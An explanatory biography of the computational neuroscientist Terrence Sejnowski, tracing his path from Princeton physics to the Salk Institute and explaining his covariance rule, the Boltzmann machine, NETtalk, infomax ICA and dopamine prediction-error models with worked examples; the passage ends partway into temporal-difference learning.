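# Terrence Sejnowski: his career from Princeton physics to computational neuroscience at the Salk Institute

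## How did a theoretical physicist come to study the brain?

Terrence Sejnowski, born in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1947, is a physicist turned neurobiologist who heads the Computational Neurobiology Laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. He helped found computational neuroscience, which uses mathematical models and simulations, tested against experiments, to study how nervous systems process information. His work also matters to artificial intelligence because the small neural networks he trained in the 1980s, largely to understand the brain, are early relatives of those in today's chatbots.

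### Neurons, networks and weights

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. When incoming signals push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold, it fires, sending a brief pulse down its fibre to other neurons. One neuron acts on the next at a junction called a synapse, which can be excitatory, pushing the receiving neuron towards firing, or inhibitory, holding it back. According to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots*, neuroscientists had known the outline of this for decades by the 1980s and were studying circuits of a few cells to see how firing in one affected its neighbours.

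A neural network is a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons, whose behaviour depends on the strengths of their connections. Each connection's strength is a number called its weight, which corresponds to the strength of a synapse. In a Salk Institute podcast, Sejnowski described the basic unit as adding up its positive and negative inputs and staying silent until the total reaches a threshold. For example, a unit might have a threshold of 0.8 and three inputs, weighted 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4. If only the first two inputs are active, the total is 1.1 and the unit switches on. If the third is also active, the total drops to 0.7 and the unit stays off. If the third weight were −0.2 instead, the same three inputs would add up to 0.9 and the unit would switch on.

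What a network does depends on its weights, and a large network has far too many to set by hand. A learning algorithm is a rule for changing the weights from examples. To train a network on pictures, a programmer supplies images labelled "dog" or "banana", and the algorithm adjusts the weights as it goes through them. With enough examples, a large enough network can recognise dogs that were in none of the training pictures. Brains must do something comparable with their synapses, but nobody could say how when Sejnowski was a student.

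### Waiting for gravitational waves

Sejnowski credits his high-school radio club more than any course for his career. In a Pacific Standard interview, *What Makes You So Smart, Computational Neuroscientist?*, he recalled that Mike Stimac, the teacher who ran the club, liked big projects, such as putting an antenna on the school roof to bounce signals off the moon. Sejnowski became the club's president and learned to plan long projects and manage people. He then studied physics at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland, now part of Case Western Reserve University, and earned his bachelor's degree in 1968. By his third year he was taking graduate courses. According to Case Western Reserve University's *A Pioneering Mind*, he studied general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with Joseph Weinberg, a veteran of the Manhattan Project.

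Sejnowski's interest in relativity led him to Princeton and to John Wheeler, one of the field's leading theorists. He says Wheeler taught him how to think about a problem and how to tell whether it was important. Sejnowski worked on black holes and gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that accelerating masses produce. He received his master's degree in 1970.

Nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave. The physicist Joseph Weber had claimed to have detected one with an aluminium cylinder, but Sejnowski attributes that result to a bug in Weber's computer program. Sejnowski calculated how strong the waves from every known source should be and found that the existing detectors were about a thousand times too insensitive. Theorists could keep refining their predictions but couldn't test them by experiment. Sejnowski found that discouraging for someone young who wanted to make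 an advance.

Sejnowski's recollections differ on how long he expected to wait for detectors that could find gravitational waves. In one account he thought they were 30 years off; according to Case Western Reserve University's profile, he correctly predicted 40. The LIGO observatory in the United States made the first direct detection in September 2015, 45 years after his master's degree and about 40 after the mid-1970s, when he was turning to the brain. The 40-year forecast was therefore close, and the 30-year forecast was too short by at least a decade. Both figures, however, come from accounts published after the detection, when the answer was known. In the Pacific Standard interview, which he gave before the detection, he named no number of years and said only that progress had clearly required something enormous, either a satellite or a huge array of detectors. That judgement has held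 up well, since LIGO needed instruments with arms four kilometres long.

Sejnowski left relativity for lack of data, and he traces his interest in the brain to the summer he studied for Princeton's qualifying exam in physics. The exam took a week, with a different topic every morning or afternoon, and he needed something else to read while he crammed. He told Hopkin, in *Physics Meets the Brain*, that he spent the summer reading books about the brain and discovered that neuroscientists could not answer basic questions such as how the brain stores a memory. Princeton also let him take courses in biology, psychology and the history of science, which he told Princeton Alumni Weekly (*Meet Terrence J. Sejnowski*, 2013) had strongly influenced his career. He learned about David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles sight. He also learned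 from the biologist Mark Konishi how barn owls locate sounds and how birds acquire their songs.

Friends in biology also helped lead Sejnowski to study the brain. In the 1970s, he thought biology was about to produce a great deal of data, both from genetics and from recordings of neurons. He has since compared his choice with that of friends who went into particle physics, many of whom had to look for other jobs.

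### Hopfield, the thesis and the covariance rule

To write about neurons as a physics student, Sejnowski needed an adviser who would allow it. John Hopfield, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his 1982 neural network, taught physics at Princeton from 1964 to 1980 and was moving towards neuroscience at the time. Sejnowski says that seeing a physicist of Hopfield's stature move into neuroscience, which physicists did not normally do, made it possible for him to do the same. Hopfield's approach to supervision probably helped too. Hopfield's own doctoral adviser had given him a few unsolved problems and left him to work on them. Hopfield told The Daily Princetonian (2024) that he tried to treat his best students similarly, encouraging them to think for themselves and not to fear unpopular ideas.

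Sejnowski received his doctorate in 1978 for his thesis, *A Stochastic Model of Nonlinearly Interacting Neurons*, but he had already published much of the theory in papers in 1976 and 1977. "Stochastic" in the title means that chance plays a part, so the equations track the neurons' average voltages and how those voltages vary together. "Nonlinearly" means that a neuron's firing rate is not proportional to its voltage. The model generalised an older one of the horseshoe crab's eye, in which neighbouring light-sensitive units inhibit one another.

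The central quantity is covariance, which measures whether two things rise and fall together. In Sejnowski's equations, the average firing rates controlled which covariances the network stored and which it retrieved. It was still unclear how a synapse could store a covariance.

The usual starting point was the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a synapse grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In its simplest mathematical form, the change in the synapse's strength, or weight, is the product of the two firing rates and a small constant that sets the speed of learning. Sejnowski, Chattarji and Stanton (1989) explain in *Induction of Synaptic Plasticity by Hebbian Covariance in the Hippocampus* that a synapse can apply this rule using only local information, and that a network of such synapses can link whole patterns of activity after a single exposure.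 They also point out that because firing rates are never negative, the weights can only increase, and eventually every synapse reaches its maximum. Letting all the weights decay slowly prevents this but erases memories at the same rate.

Sejnowski's remedy was to measure each neuron's activity from its own average:

change in weight = ε × (A − average of A) × (B − average of B)

Here A and B are the firing rates of the sending and receiving neurons, and ε is the small constant. The weight rises if both neurons fire above their average rates and falls if one fires above its average and the other below.

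An example shows the difference. Neuron A fires at 15, 15, 5 and 5 pulses a second at four successive moments, an average of 10. Neuron B averages 20 pulses a second, and ε is 0.001. The table gives the total change in weight over the four moments for three possible firing patterns of B.

| B's behaviour | B's firing rates | Simple Hebb rule | Covariance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises and falls with A | 30, 30, 10, 10 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
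| Unrelated to A | 30, 10, 30, 10 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Moves opposite to A | 10, 10, 30, 30 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

In the first row, A is 5 above its average at the first moment and B is 10 above, so the weight gains 0.001 × 5 × 10, or 0.05. At the third moment A is 5 below and B is 10 below, and because the product of two negatives is positive, the weight gains another 0.05. Four such steps add 0.2. Under the simple Hebb rule, the weight grows in all three rows, even when the neurons' activity is unrelated. The two columns always differ by 0.8, the amount that chance coincidences contribute at these average rates. Subtracting it leaves only the change due to the real relationship between the neurons. Later mathematical analysis showed that the covariance rule gives the best signal-to-noise ratio for simple associative memories.

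The arithmetic implies, oddly, that a synapse between two unusually quiet neurons should get stronger, although hardly anything is passing through it. Experiments would have to show whether real synapses behave this way, and Sejnowski had applied his rule to a structure where it could be tested, the cerebellum, which lies at the back of the brain and helps to adjust movements. Its large Purkinje cells receive signals from many thin parallel fibres and from a powerful climbing fibre. He predicted that the synapse from a parallel fibre would change in proportion to the covariance between that fibre's firing and the climbing fibre's. The synapse would therefore strengthen under some conditions and weaken under others, whereas earlier proposals had it changing in only one direction.

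In the cerebellum, repeatedly pairing the two inputs, at least tens of times, causes lasting weakening of the parallel-fibre synapse (Gilbert, 2021). Sejnowski's formula, taken at face value, predicts that the synapse would strengthen instead.

The rule worked better in the hippocampus, a region essential to forming memories. Sejnowski and two colleagues stimulated two pathways onto the same cells in thin slices of hippocampal tissue. The strong input came in bursts of five pulses, with 200 milliseconds between bursts. The weak input came as single shocks, five a second. The weak synapses grew stronger when the shocks landed in the middle of the bursts, and weakened for at least 30 minutes and as long as three hours when the shocks fell between bursts. Shocks at both times, which made the covariance zero, produced no net change.

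The result matches the pattern in the table, though it came from the theory's own author, a dozen years after the prediction. The match was also incomplete. Under the formula, a synapse should weaken when its input is silent while the receiving cell is strongly active. Other laboratories had seen this weakening, but it faded sooner and needed stronger stimulation. The strong input in these experiments produced no measurable weakening of this kind. Sejnowski and colleagues acknowledged that the hippocampus might only approximate the covariance rule.

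### Learning to do experiments

In 1978 all this was still theory, and Sejnowski had never recorded from neurons professionally. That summer he took a neurobiology course at Woods Hole, the marine research centre in Massachusetts. The date is fairly secure because Sejnowski (2018) writes in *The Deep Learning Revolution* that he spoke there in August 2018, 40 years after his first visit, and Hopkin also gives 1978.

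After his doctorate, Sejnowski spent 1978–79 in the Princeton laboratory of the biologist Alan Gelperin, and then worked with Stephen Kuffler in the neurobiology department of Harvard Medical School from 1979 to 1981. The Salk podcast takes him from his doctorate to Woods Hole and on to Harvard, but it seems to have left out the Princeton position. Hopkin writes that he was already a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton when he signed up for the Woods Hole course, and the Salk Institute's official profile, *Terrence Sejnowski, PhD*, lists a fellowship in biology at Princeton before the one at Harvard.

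At Harvard he studied the bullfrog's sympathetic ganglia, clusters of neurons beside the spine that relay commands to the body's organs. *Peptidergic and muscarinic excitation at amphibian sympathetic synapses* (Kuffler and Sejnowski, 1983) describes two slow kinds of excitation that these neurons receive in addition to fast signals. One comes from acetylcholine, a common chemical messenger, acting on muscarinic receptors. The other, which is even slower, comes from a peptide, a short chain of amino acids.

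The two men measured them with a voltage clamp, which holds the cell's voltage fixed and records the current needed to do so. This reveals the current the synapse is producing. They found that during the peptide's slow excitation, the membrane's conductance, the ease with which current crosses it, fell in nearly all the cells. A fast excitatory synapse instead raises conductance by opening channels in the membrane. The peptide was exciting the cell by making it less leaky. Lower conductance also strengthens the cell's response to every other signal it receives, because if conductance halves, the same input current moves the voltage twice as far.

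Such a synapse is hard to fit into the models in Sejnowski's thesis, or into most neural networks since, because they represent each connection with a single number, its weight. The frog's peptide changed how the whole cell responded, over a period far longer than a single pulse.

Bench work also let him run experiments without waiting for a supernova or for a government to pay for a detector, as he would have had to in relativity. He told Case Western Reserve University's magazine that the brain was as mysterious as the universe, but "you could study it with your own hands in your own lab." At his first big neuroscience meeting, which had tens of thousands of attendees and talks in some 50 rooms at once, he looked for colleagues who built models and found them among the biophysicists, who were using mathematics to describe single neurons.

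Their approach shaped the laboratory he went on to set up in the biophysics department at Johns Hopkins University, where he held his first faculty post. One of its first projects was the nonlinear behaviour of neurons, and he was convinced that understanding it meant studying whole populations of cells. Experimenters then could hardly record from a population, so he simulated one. He was already collaborating with Geoffrey Hinton, whom he had met through a workshop in 1979.

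## What did he build with Geoffrey Hinton and others at Johns Hopkins?

Hinton had organised the 1979 workshop on neural networks. Sejnowski applied to present at it, claiming to have discovered the "machine code" of the brain, and Hinton told Case Western Reserve University's magazine that he "couldn't decide whether they were crazy or brilliant." The two became friends. By 1983 Hinton was a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and Sejnowski had been at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore since about 1982. Together they found a way to train a kind of network that most of their colleagues thought could not be trained.

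### The trouble with hidden units

Researchers had known since about 1960 how to train a single layer of weights. In the perceptron, the best-known early network, every trainable unit is an output, so the examples show which units are wrong and which way their weights should move. A hidden unit is neither an input nor an output, and the examples include no correct value for it. When a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, any of its weights might be at fault. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), discouraging theoretical results at the end of the 1960s led many researchers to suspect that neural networks would never be of real use.

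Networks without hidden units cannot learn some tasks. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985), Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski gave the example of three visible units that must always have an even number switched on. Four patterns obey the rule: all three off, or any two on. If the four are equally common, each unit is on half the time and each pair is on together a quarter of the time, just as if the three units switched at random. Connections between pairs of these units therefore cannot learn the rule. A hidden unit connected to all three can capture it if its weights are adjusted suitably.

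### Hopfield's network

The mathematics came from Hopfield, Sejnowski's former thesis adviser. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described a network of on-off units in which each connection has the same weight in both directions. The units apply the usual threshold rule one at a time, in random order. Hopfield assigned every pattern of activity a number, its "energy", and showed that no update ever raises it, so the network settles into a pattern whose energy cannot be lowered by switching any single unit. He chose the weights so that the stored memories were patterns of this kind. Given a fragment of a memory, the network could then fill in the rest, much as a person might recall a full journal reference from part of it. With 100 units, it could hold about 15 random patterns before recall broke down badly.

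### From energy to probability

Hinton and Sejnowski wanted to use such a network for perception. A line in a drawing could depict any of a large number of edges in three dimensions, and people somehow settle on the combination that makes most sense. In Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Analyzing Cooperative Computation*, each unit stands for a hypothesis, such as the presence of a particular edge. A positive weight between two units means that the hypotheses support each other, and a negative weight means that they conflict. The energy measures how badly a combination of hypotheses violates these constraints:

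energy = −(sum of the weights between units that are both on) + (sum of the thresholds of units that are on)

Suppose two units are joined by a weight of 3 and each has a threshold of 1. If only the first is on, the energy is 1. If both are on, it is −3 + 2, or −1. Switching on the second unit therefore lowers the energy by 2, which is that unit's energy gap, ΔE. The unit can compute the gap from its own input, because ΔE is its total input minus its threshold, here 3 − 1.

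In Hopfield's network the second unit would now be sure to switch on. Always going downhill suits a memory, since the nearest low point is the one wanted, but it can trap a network that is looking for the best interpretation overall. Hinton and Sejnowski adapted a method from 1953 that physicists used to simulate matter at a given temperature, and let each unit decide partly by chance:

probability of being on = 1 / (1 + exp(−ΔE/T))

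T acts as a temperature. With ΔE = 2, the unit switches on with probability 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 4. At very high temperatures the probability is close to 0.5, and as T approaches zero the rule becomes Hopfield's. Because units sometimes switch to the worse state, the network can escape a poor solution. Starting at a high temperature and cooling slowly, as in annealing metal, lets the network find a good region first and then a good point within it.

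If the network runs for long enough at one temperature, it reaches thermal equilibrium. Its units keep switching, but the share of time it spends in each pattern settles to a value that depends only on the pattern's energy. At T = 1, a pattern whose energy is 2 lower than another's appears about 7.4 times as often. The nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann worked out this relationship for matter, so Hinton and Sejnowski named the network a Boltzmann machine.

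### Learning with data and without

Once energy fixes how often each pattern appears, changing the weights changes those frequencies in a predictable way. Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, turned this into a learning rule that works with hidden units. Training has two phases. In the data phase, the examples fix the visible units one pattern at a time, the hidden units settle to equilibrium, and the program counts how often each pair of units is on together. In the free-running phase nothing is fixed, and the program counts again while the network produces patterns of its own. Each weight then changes as follows:

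change in weight = ε × (co-activity with data − co-activity running freely)

Suppose two units are on together 70% of the time when the network is given data and 40% of the time when it runs freely, and the learning rate ε is 0.1. The weight between them rises by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.4), or 0.03, which makes them more likely to come on together the next time the network runs freely. If the percentages were swapped, the weight would fall by 0.03. Sejnowski's earlier covariance rule subtracted the coincidences expected by chance, whereas the Boltzmann rule subtracts those the network already produces without data, so learning stops once the network reproduces the statistics of the data on its own.

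The rule shrinks a measure of the mismatch between the network and the world:

G = sum over all visible patterns of P × ln(P/P′)

P is a pattern's frequency in the data and P′ is its frequency when the network runs freely. For a single visible unit that is on 80% of the time in the data, G is 0.19 if the unit is on 50% of the time in the free-running network and 0.03 if it is on 70% of the time. G is zero only when the two frequencies match exactly. Ackley and colleagues proved that the slope of G with respect to any weight is −1/T times the difference in co-activity. The slope has this simple form because the energy is a plain sum of weights and, at equilibrium, the logarithm of a pattern's probability falls in proportion to its energy. Each connection can therefore reduce the whole network's error using only the activity of the two units it joins.

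The proof assumes that the network has reached equilibrium, and learning with hidden units can still get stuck in a set of weights that is good but not the best.

### Four codes in 35,000 rounds

The 1985 simulations tested whether hidden units would learn a useful code. In the smallest test, two groups of four visible units were connected to each other only through two hidden units. One unit in each group was on at a time, and the matching units had to come on together. Two hidden units have exactly four on-off patterns, so the network had to learn a different pattern for each matching pair. Starting from weights of zero, it did so in all 250 trials.

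The network took a median of 110 learning cycles, and 1,810 in the worst trial. Each cycle involved 16 coolings, eight with data and eight without. Each cooling, with the counting afterwards, lasted 20 rounds, and in each round every free unit had on average one chance to switch. A typical run therefore needed about 35,000 rounds for ten units to arrive at four codes. With eight units in each group and three hidden units, the median rose to 1,570 cycles, and four of the 20 runs had found only seven of the eight codes after 4,000 cycles. A bigger network with more hidden units than it needed reached 98.6% accuracy.

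Ackley and colleagues called their own algorithm "very slow". It has to wait for equilibrium on every example, and it then relies on a small difference between two noisy counts. Their simulations used only the sign of that difference, moving each weight up or down by a fixed step, because a proportional step large enough to make progress in some directions overshot wildly in others.

Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, largely replaced the Boltzmann machine's learning algorithm. Backpropagation needs only one pass forwards through the network to get an answer and one pass backwards to work out how much each connection contributed to the error. Hinton kept working on Boltzmann machines. His 1989 paper *Deterministic Boltzmann Learning Performs Steepest Descent in Weight-Space* analysed a much faster version without the random switching, and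 *An Efficient Learning Procedure for Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2012), by Salakhutdinov and Hinton, presented a new method for machines with many hidden layers. According to *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of Hopfield, the original Boltzmann machine was the first of Hinton's accomplishments that the Nobel committee cited in awarding his prize.

### NETtalk

Sejnowski's best-known network from these years was NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English. He built it with Charles Rosenberg of Princeton's Cognitive Science Laboratory. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) mention that they tried both Boltzmann learning and the newer method, backpropagation, but they reported results only for backpropagation.

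English spelling made a good test because it mixes rules with exceptions. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but short in "have". Commercial systems such as DECtalk used hand-written rules plus a look-up table for common and irregular words. NETtalk used neither. It took in seven letters at a time and was trained to output the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, for the middle one, using the three letters on either side as context. The text then moved along by one letter. Silent letters had their own symbol, so "phone" became five outputs, two of them blanks.

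Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, making 203 in all. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Most of the output units stood for features of speech, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate or where in the mouth the sound is made, and the rest marked stress and syllable boundaries. The program picked the phoneme whose features best matched the output. The standard network had 18,629 adjustable numbers, including thresholds.

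The formula for a unit's output has the same shape as the Boltzmann machine's probability, but here it gives a steady value between 0 and 1, which lets the program trace errors backwards. Suppose an output unit gives 0.6 when it should give 1, an error of 0.4. Multiplying the error by how steeply the unit's output responds to its input, 0.24 at that point, gives an error signal of 0.096. A hidden unit with an output of 0.8 is connected to this unit by a weight of 0.5, so it receives half the signal. Multiplying that by the hidden unit's own steepness, 0.16, gives about 0.008. At a learning rate of 1, the weight between the two units rises by 0.096 × 0.8, or 0.077, and the weight from an active input to the hidden unit rises by 0.008. In the full network, a hidden unit adds up such signals from all 26 outputs, and the program averages the weight changes over several letters.

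Sejnowski and Rosenberg used two training texts. The first was a phonetic transcription of 1,024 words of informal speech by a first grader. The second was a 20,012-word pocket dictionary, from which they also took the 1,000 most common words.

| Training | Test | Phonemes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Child's speech, 50 passes | The same 1,024 words | 95% |
| Child's speech | The next 439 words from the same child | 78% |
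| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | The same 1,000 words | 98% |
| 1,000 common words, 120 hidden units | The whole dictionary | 77% |
| The same network after five more passes, through the dictionary | The whole dictionary | 90% |

The 77% includes the 1,000 words the network had already learned, but excluding them would lower it by only about a percentage point. More importantly, these are percentages of phonemes, not words. If errors fell independently, a five-phoneme word would be entirely right 77% of the time at 95% accuracy, but only 29% of the time at 78%. A network with no hidden units, trained on the common words, reached 82%. The single-layer methods of 1960 could thus have handled most of English pronunciation. The hidden units helped with the rest, where the sound of a letter depends on combinations of its neighbours.

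Sejnowski and Rosenberg played the network's output through DECtalk's synthesiser, which made the sounds. At first the network used one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, so the speech sounded like babbling. Then it learned the word boundaries and produced something like invented words. After ten passes through the training data, listeners could understand it. Sejnowski told Case Western Reserve University's magazine that everybody was amazed and that he appeared on the *Today* show.

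NETtalk could pronounce text but not understand it, which was an obvious objection at the time. It had no information about grammar or meaning, so it could not dependably choose between the two pronunciations of "read". Sejnowski and Rosenberg had not claimed that it understood text. They were modelling only the step from letters to sounds, and they called the network too simple to be a good model of how people learn to read. Children can already talk and know what words mean before they start learning to read.

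Storing the dictionary with its stresses took nearly 2,000,000 bits, while they estimated that the whole network needed about 80,000, so it could not have reached 90% by memorising the dictionary. Their better reply was to look at what the hidden units had learned. They averaged the activity of the 80 hidden units for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, then grouped the pairings by similarity. Vowels and consonants separated completely, although nobody had programmed the hidden units to divide them. Three networks that started from different random weights ended with entirely different weights but nearly the same groupings.

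They suggested from this that neuroscientists may not be able to tell what a circuit does from the detailed wiring of the cortex, and should look for stable properties in groups of cells. Three small networks trained on one task are weak evidence for a claim about the cortex. Still, it gave experimenters something to look for, and it is the sort of result Sejnowski wanted from his simulations.

### Was the Boltzmann machine first, and is it the most brain-like?

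The Salk Institute's *Salk Professor Terrence Sejnowski wins Brain Prize* (2024) claims that the Boltzmann machine became the first algorithm to solve the problem of learning in multilayered networks in 1985, and that it remains the most biologically plausible one. Sejnowski put the first claim more loosely in an interview for UC San Diego's *The Brains Behind Today's AI Revolution*, saying that multilayer learning was "invented in the 1980s when it was generally believed to be impossible."

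The claim to be first is wrong as it stands. In Soviet Ukraine in 1965, Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published a method that built networks layer by layer. It fitted each unit to the data by regression, discarded the units that predicted badly on separate data, and used the rest as inputs to the next layer. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network eight layers deep. In Japan, Shun'ichi Amari proposed in 1967 to train all the layers together by adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the error, and one of his students simulated a network with two trainable layers. Paul Werbos set out the efficient backward calculation in his 1974 Harvard thesis, though he explicitly applied it to neural networks only later. Hinton put Werbos's thesis first when he credited backpropagation in 1989.

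A narrower claim can be defended, with an earlier date than the Salk Institute gives. By June 1983 Hinton and Sejnowski had a general learning rule for hidden units in networks with loops, where activity flows in both directions. Ivakhnenko's networks ran in one direction only, and Hopfield had remarked in 1982 that earlier attempts to analyse networks with strong backward connections had been intractable. The 1983 rule also preceded the 1985 and 1986 papers that made backpropagation popular. Within American AI, where the failure of the perceptron had discouraged a generation of researchers, it was probably the first convincing sign that hidden units could learn.

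The claim about biology is stronger. A synapse could in principle apply the Boltzmann rule, which, like Hebb's, needs only local information. Backpropagation needs a second set of signals to carry errors backwards through the network, and Hinton's later overview, *Boltzmann Machines*, describes avoiding them as an advantage of his and Sejnowski's rule. Sejnowski recalls of those years, "We were convinced that we had figured out how the brain works."

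Hinton and Sejnowski were more careful in print, writing in *Analyzing Cooperative Computation* that the model "is not a realistic model of processing in cerebral cortex". It requires the connection from one neuron to another to be exactly as strong as the connection back, which they thought unlikely in the cortex. They argued that a network with unequal connections behaves much like an equal one with added noise, and that real neurons are noisy anyway, perhaps usefully. They left another difficulty unanswered. The same coincident activity has to strengthen a synapse in the data phase and weaken it in the free-running phase, so some signal would have to switch every synapse in the network between strengthening and weakening.

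The superlative is even harder to defend. Hinton's 1989 version included a simple way for learning to make the weights equal in both directions, which removes the requirement he and Sejnowski had found least believable. On that point, at least, a later algorithm from the same family is closer to biology than the 1985 original. Hinton judged the 1989 version more plausible than backpropagation.

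## What did he and his collaborators find at the Salk Institute?

Sejnowski left Johns Hopkins in 1988 for joint posts at UC San Diego and the Salk Institute, a private biology research centre in nearby La Jolla. Case Western Reserve University dates the move to the late 1980s. Some accounts date it to the 1990s, perhaps because the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, made him an investigator in 1991. The charity employs its investigators and covers much of their research costs, while they keep their laboratories at their home institutions. It reviews their work as a whole every few years instead of approving each project. Sejnowski reportedly held the post until 2018.

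He brought engineers, electrophysiologists, mathematicians and computer scientists into his Salk laboratory. Peter Thomas, a mathematician who worked there from 2000 to 2004, told Case Western Reserve University's magazine that people did experiments in one room while theorists typed in carrels next door. Whiteboards lined the hallways, and twice a week a bell rang for tea. The researchers put new data into their models and used the models to come up with further experiments.

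### Patricia Churchland and the levels of the brain

Patricia Churchland, a philosopher at UC San Diego, had argued in the 1980s that philosophers could not understand the mind without neuroscience. In *The Computational Brain* (1992), she and Sejnowski rejected the view that psychologists and AI researchers could leave the brain's hardware to biologists. Many in those fields had drawn this conclusion from David Marr, a vision researcher who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. They thought this distinction allowed them to study the problem and the procedure without studying the hardware.

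Churchland and Sejnowski replied that the hardware limits which procedures are possible. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond, so someone who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. That rules out most ordinary computer programs and favours many cells working at once. The hardware also has many levels, from molecules through synapses, neurons and networks to whole brain systems. A discovery at one level, such as the slow peptide signal Sejnowski had studied in bullfrogs at Harvard, can overturn a theory at another.

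The book's other main argument was that a brain can spread a task over many units. Sejnowski told UC San Diego that early networks had demonstrated this, with each unit making a small contribution, and that the units' activity resembled the responses of real neurons. In 1988, he and Sidney Lehky had published an example, a network they trained to work out the curvature of a surface from its shading. Although they had not trained it to find edges, its hidden units came to respond best to bars and edges at particular angles, much like cells in the visual cortex that neuroscientists had taken for edge detectors.

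Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that an experimenter cannot tell what a cell is for just from what excites it, and must also find out where its output goes. The resemblance shows that edge detection was not the only possible explanation of the cortical cells' responses. It doesn't show that the cortex learned by backpropagation, as the network did, or even that those cells deal with shading.

### Anthony Bell and the two microphones

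Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers separate signals from recordings in which they are mixed. Suppose two people, A and B, talk at once in front of two microphones:

microphone 1 = A + 0.5 × B

microphone 2 = 0.5 × A + B

Subtracting half of the second recording from the first cancels B and leaves 0.75 × A. Subtracting half of the first from the second leaves 0.75 × B. This is simple algebra when the proportions are known, but ICA has to find them using only the mixed recordings.

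This is possible because the two voices are independent, meaning that knowing how loud one is at a given instant doesn't help you predict how loud the other is. The recordings are dependent, since each contains both voices. Covariance, the quantity in Sejnowski's thesis, is too weak a test here because many wrong ways of unmixing the recordings also produce outputs with zero covariance.

Anthony Bell, a postdoctoral researcher in the laboratory, worked on the problem with Sejnowski. In *An Information-Maximization Approach to Blind Separation and Blind Deconvolution* (1995), they fed the recordings into a network with one output per microphone. Each output uses the same formula as NETtalk's units, giving a value between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, infomax, adjusts the weights so that the outputs together carry as much information about the inputs as possible. If both outputs carried the same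 voice, half of what they carried would be repetition, so increasing the total information tends to separate the voices.

The learning rule, leaving out the thresholds, is:

change in W = ε × [(Wᵀ)⁻¹ + (1 − 2y)xᵀ]

W is the grid of weights, x the list of microphone readings and y the list of outputs. The raised T means swapping rows and columns, and the −1 means taking the matrix inverse. With one microphone and one output, the rule becomes ε × [1/w + (1 − 2y)x]. For a reading of 2 and a weight of 0.5, the output is 0.73 and the bracket is 2 − 0.92 = 1.08, so the weight rises. For the same reading and a weight of 2, the output is 0.98 and the bracket is 0.5 − 1.93 = −1.43, so the weight falls. The first term keeps the weight from shrinking to zero, which would leave the output constant, and the second keeps the output from sticking at its maximum. With several outputs, the first term also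 grows very large when two of them nearly compute the same thing, which pushes them to differ.

To test the rule, Bell and Sejnowski recorded speakers one at a time, for seven seconds each, and mixed the recordings on a computer. The network separated mixtures of up to ten voices. It failed when the mixtures were nearly identical or when more than one source was Gaussian noise, whose bell-curve statistics the algorithm cannot use to separate sources. It could not recover the original volumes or the order of the speakers. The mixtures also lacked the delays and echoes of a real room, and the paper treated echoes as a separate problem.

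An electrode on the scalp picks up a blend of signals from many parts of the brain, as well as from the eyes and facial muscles. The method suits these recordings better than sound recorded in a room, because the signals reach all the electrodes with practically no delay. Scott Makeig, Bell, Tzyy-Ping Jung and Sejnowski applied infomax to such recordings in 1996. Researchers now routinely use ICA to find the component produced by blinking and subtract it from the recording. Makeig and Arnaud Delorme built the method into EEGLAB, a free program with origins in Sejnowski's laboratory that became a standard tool. The user still has to judge the output, because ICA returns as many components as there are electrodes, whether or not the brain has that many independent sources. According to Case Western Reserve University, the algorithm also improved voice quality on mobile phones, and the chip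 company Qualcomm bought the start-up that one of Sejnowski's postdocs had founded to sell it.

The Gruber Foundation's *Larry Abbott, Emery Neal Brown, Terrence Sejnowski, and Haim Sompolinsky Share $500,000* (2022) wrongly credits Sejnowski with "the first unsupervised learning algorithm" for ICA. Jeanny Hérault and Christian Jutten had built a network in France in the mid-1980s that separated mixed signals without supervision, meaning that nobody gave it the right answers, and they published a full account in 1991. Each of the network's outputs inhibited the others, and the inhibition adjusted itself until the outputs were close to independent. Pierre Comon defined ICA mathematically in 1994 and gave his own algorithm for it. Bell and Sejnowski cited both pieces of work. They contributed a short rule, derived from a single principle, that could handle ten sources, whereas Hérault and Jutten's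 network could settle on a wrong answer.

### Dayan, Montague and dopamine

Infomax learns without feedback. An animal often gets crude feedback in the form of a reward, which arrives some time after the event that led to it. Peter Dayan and Read Montague, who had both been postdocs with Sejnowski, worked with him on how a brain could learn from such delayed rewards. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) proposed in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* that neurons releasing the chemical dopamine broadcast a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward previously expected.

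The evidence came from Wolfram Schultz's group, which had recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. When a monkey reached into a covered box of its own accord, more than 80% of the neurons fired a burst as its hand touched food. They did not respond that way to a bare wire. Once the monkey had learned that food was available when the box's door opened, 77% of the neurons fired at the door's opening and did not respond to the food itself, so they were evidently not just signaling reward.

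Montague and colleagues explained this with temporal-difference learning, a method that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed in the 1980s. Its central equation is:

d(t) = r(t) + g × V(t+1) − V(t)

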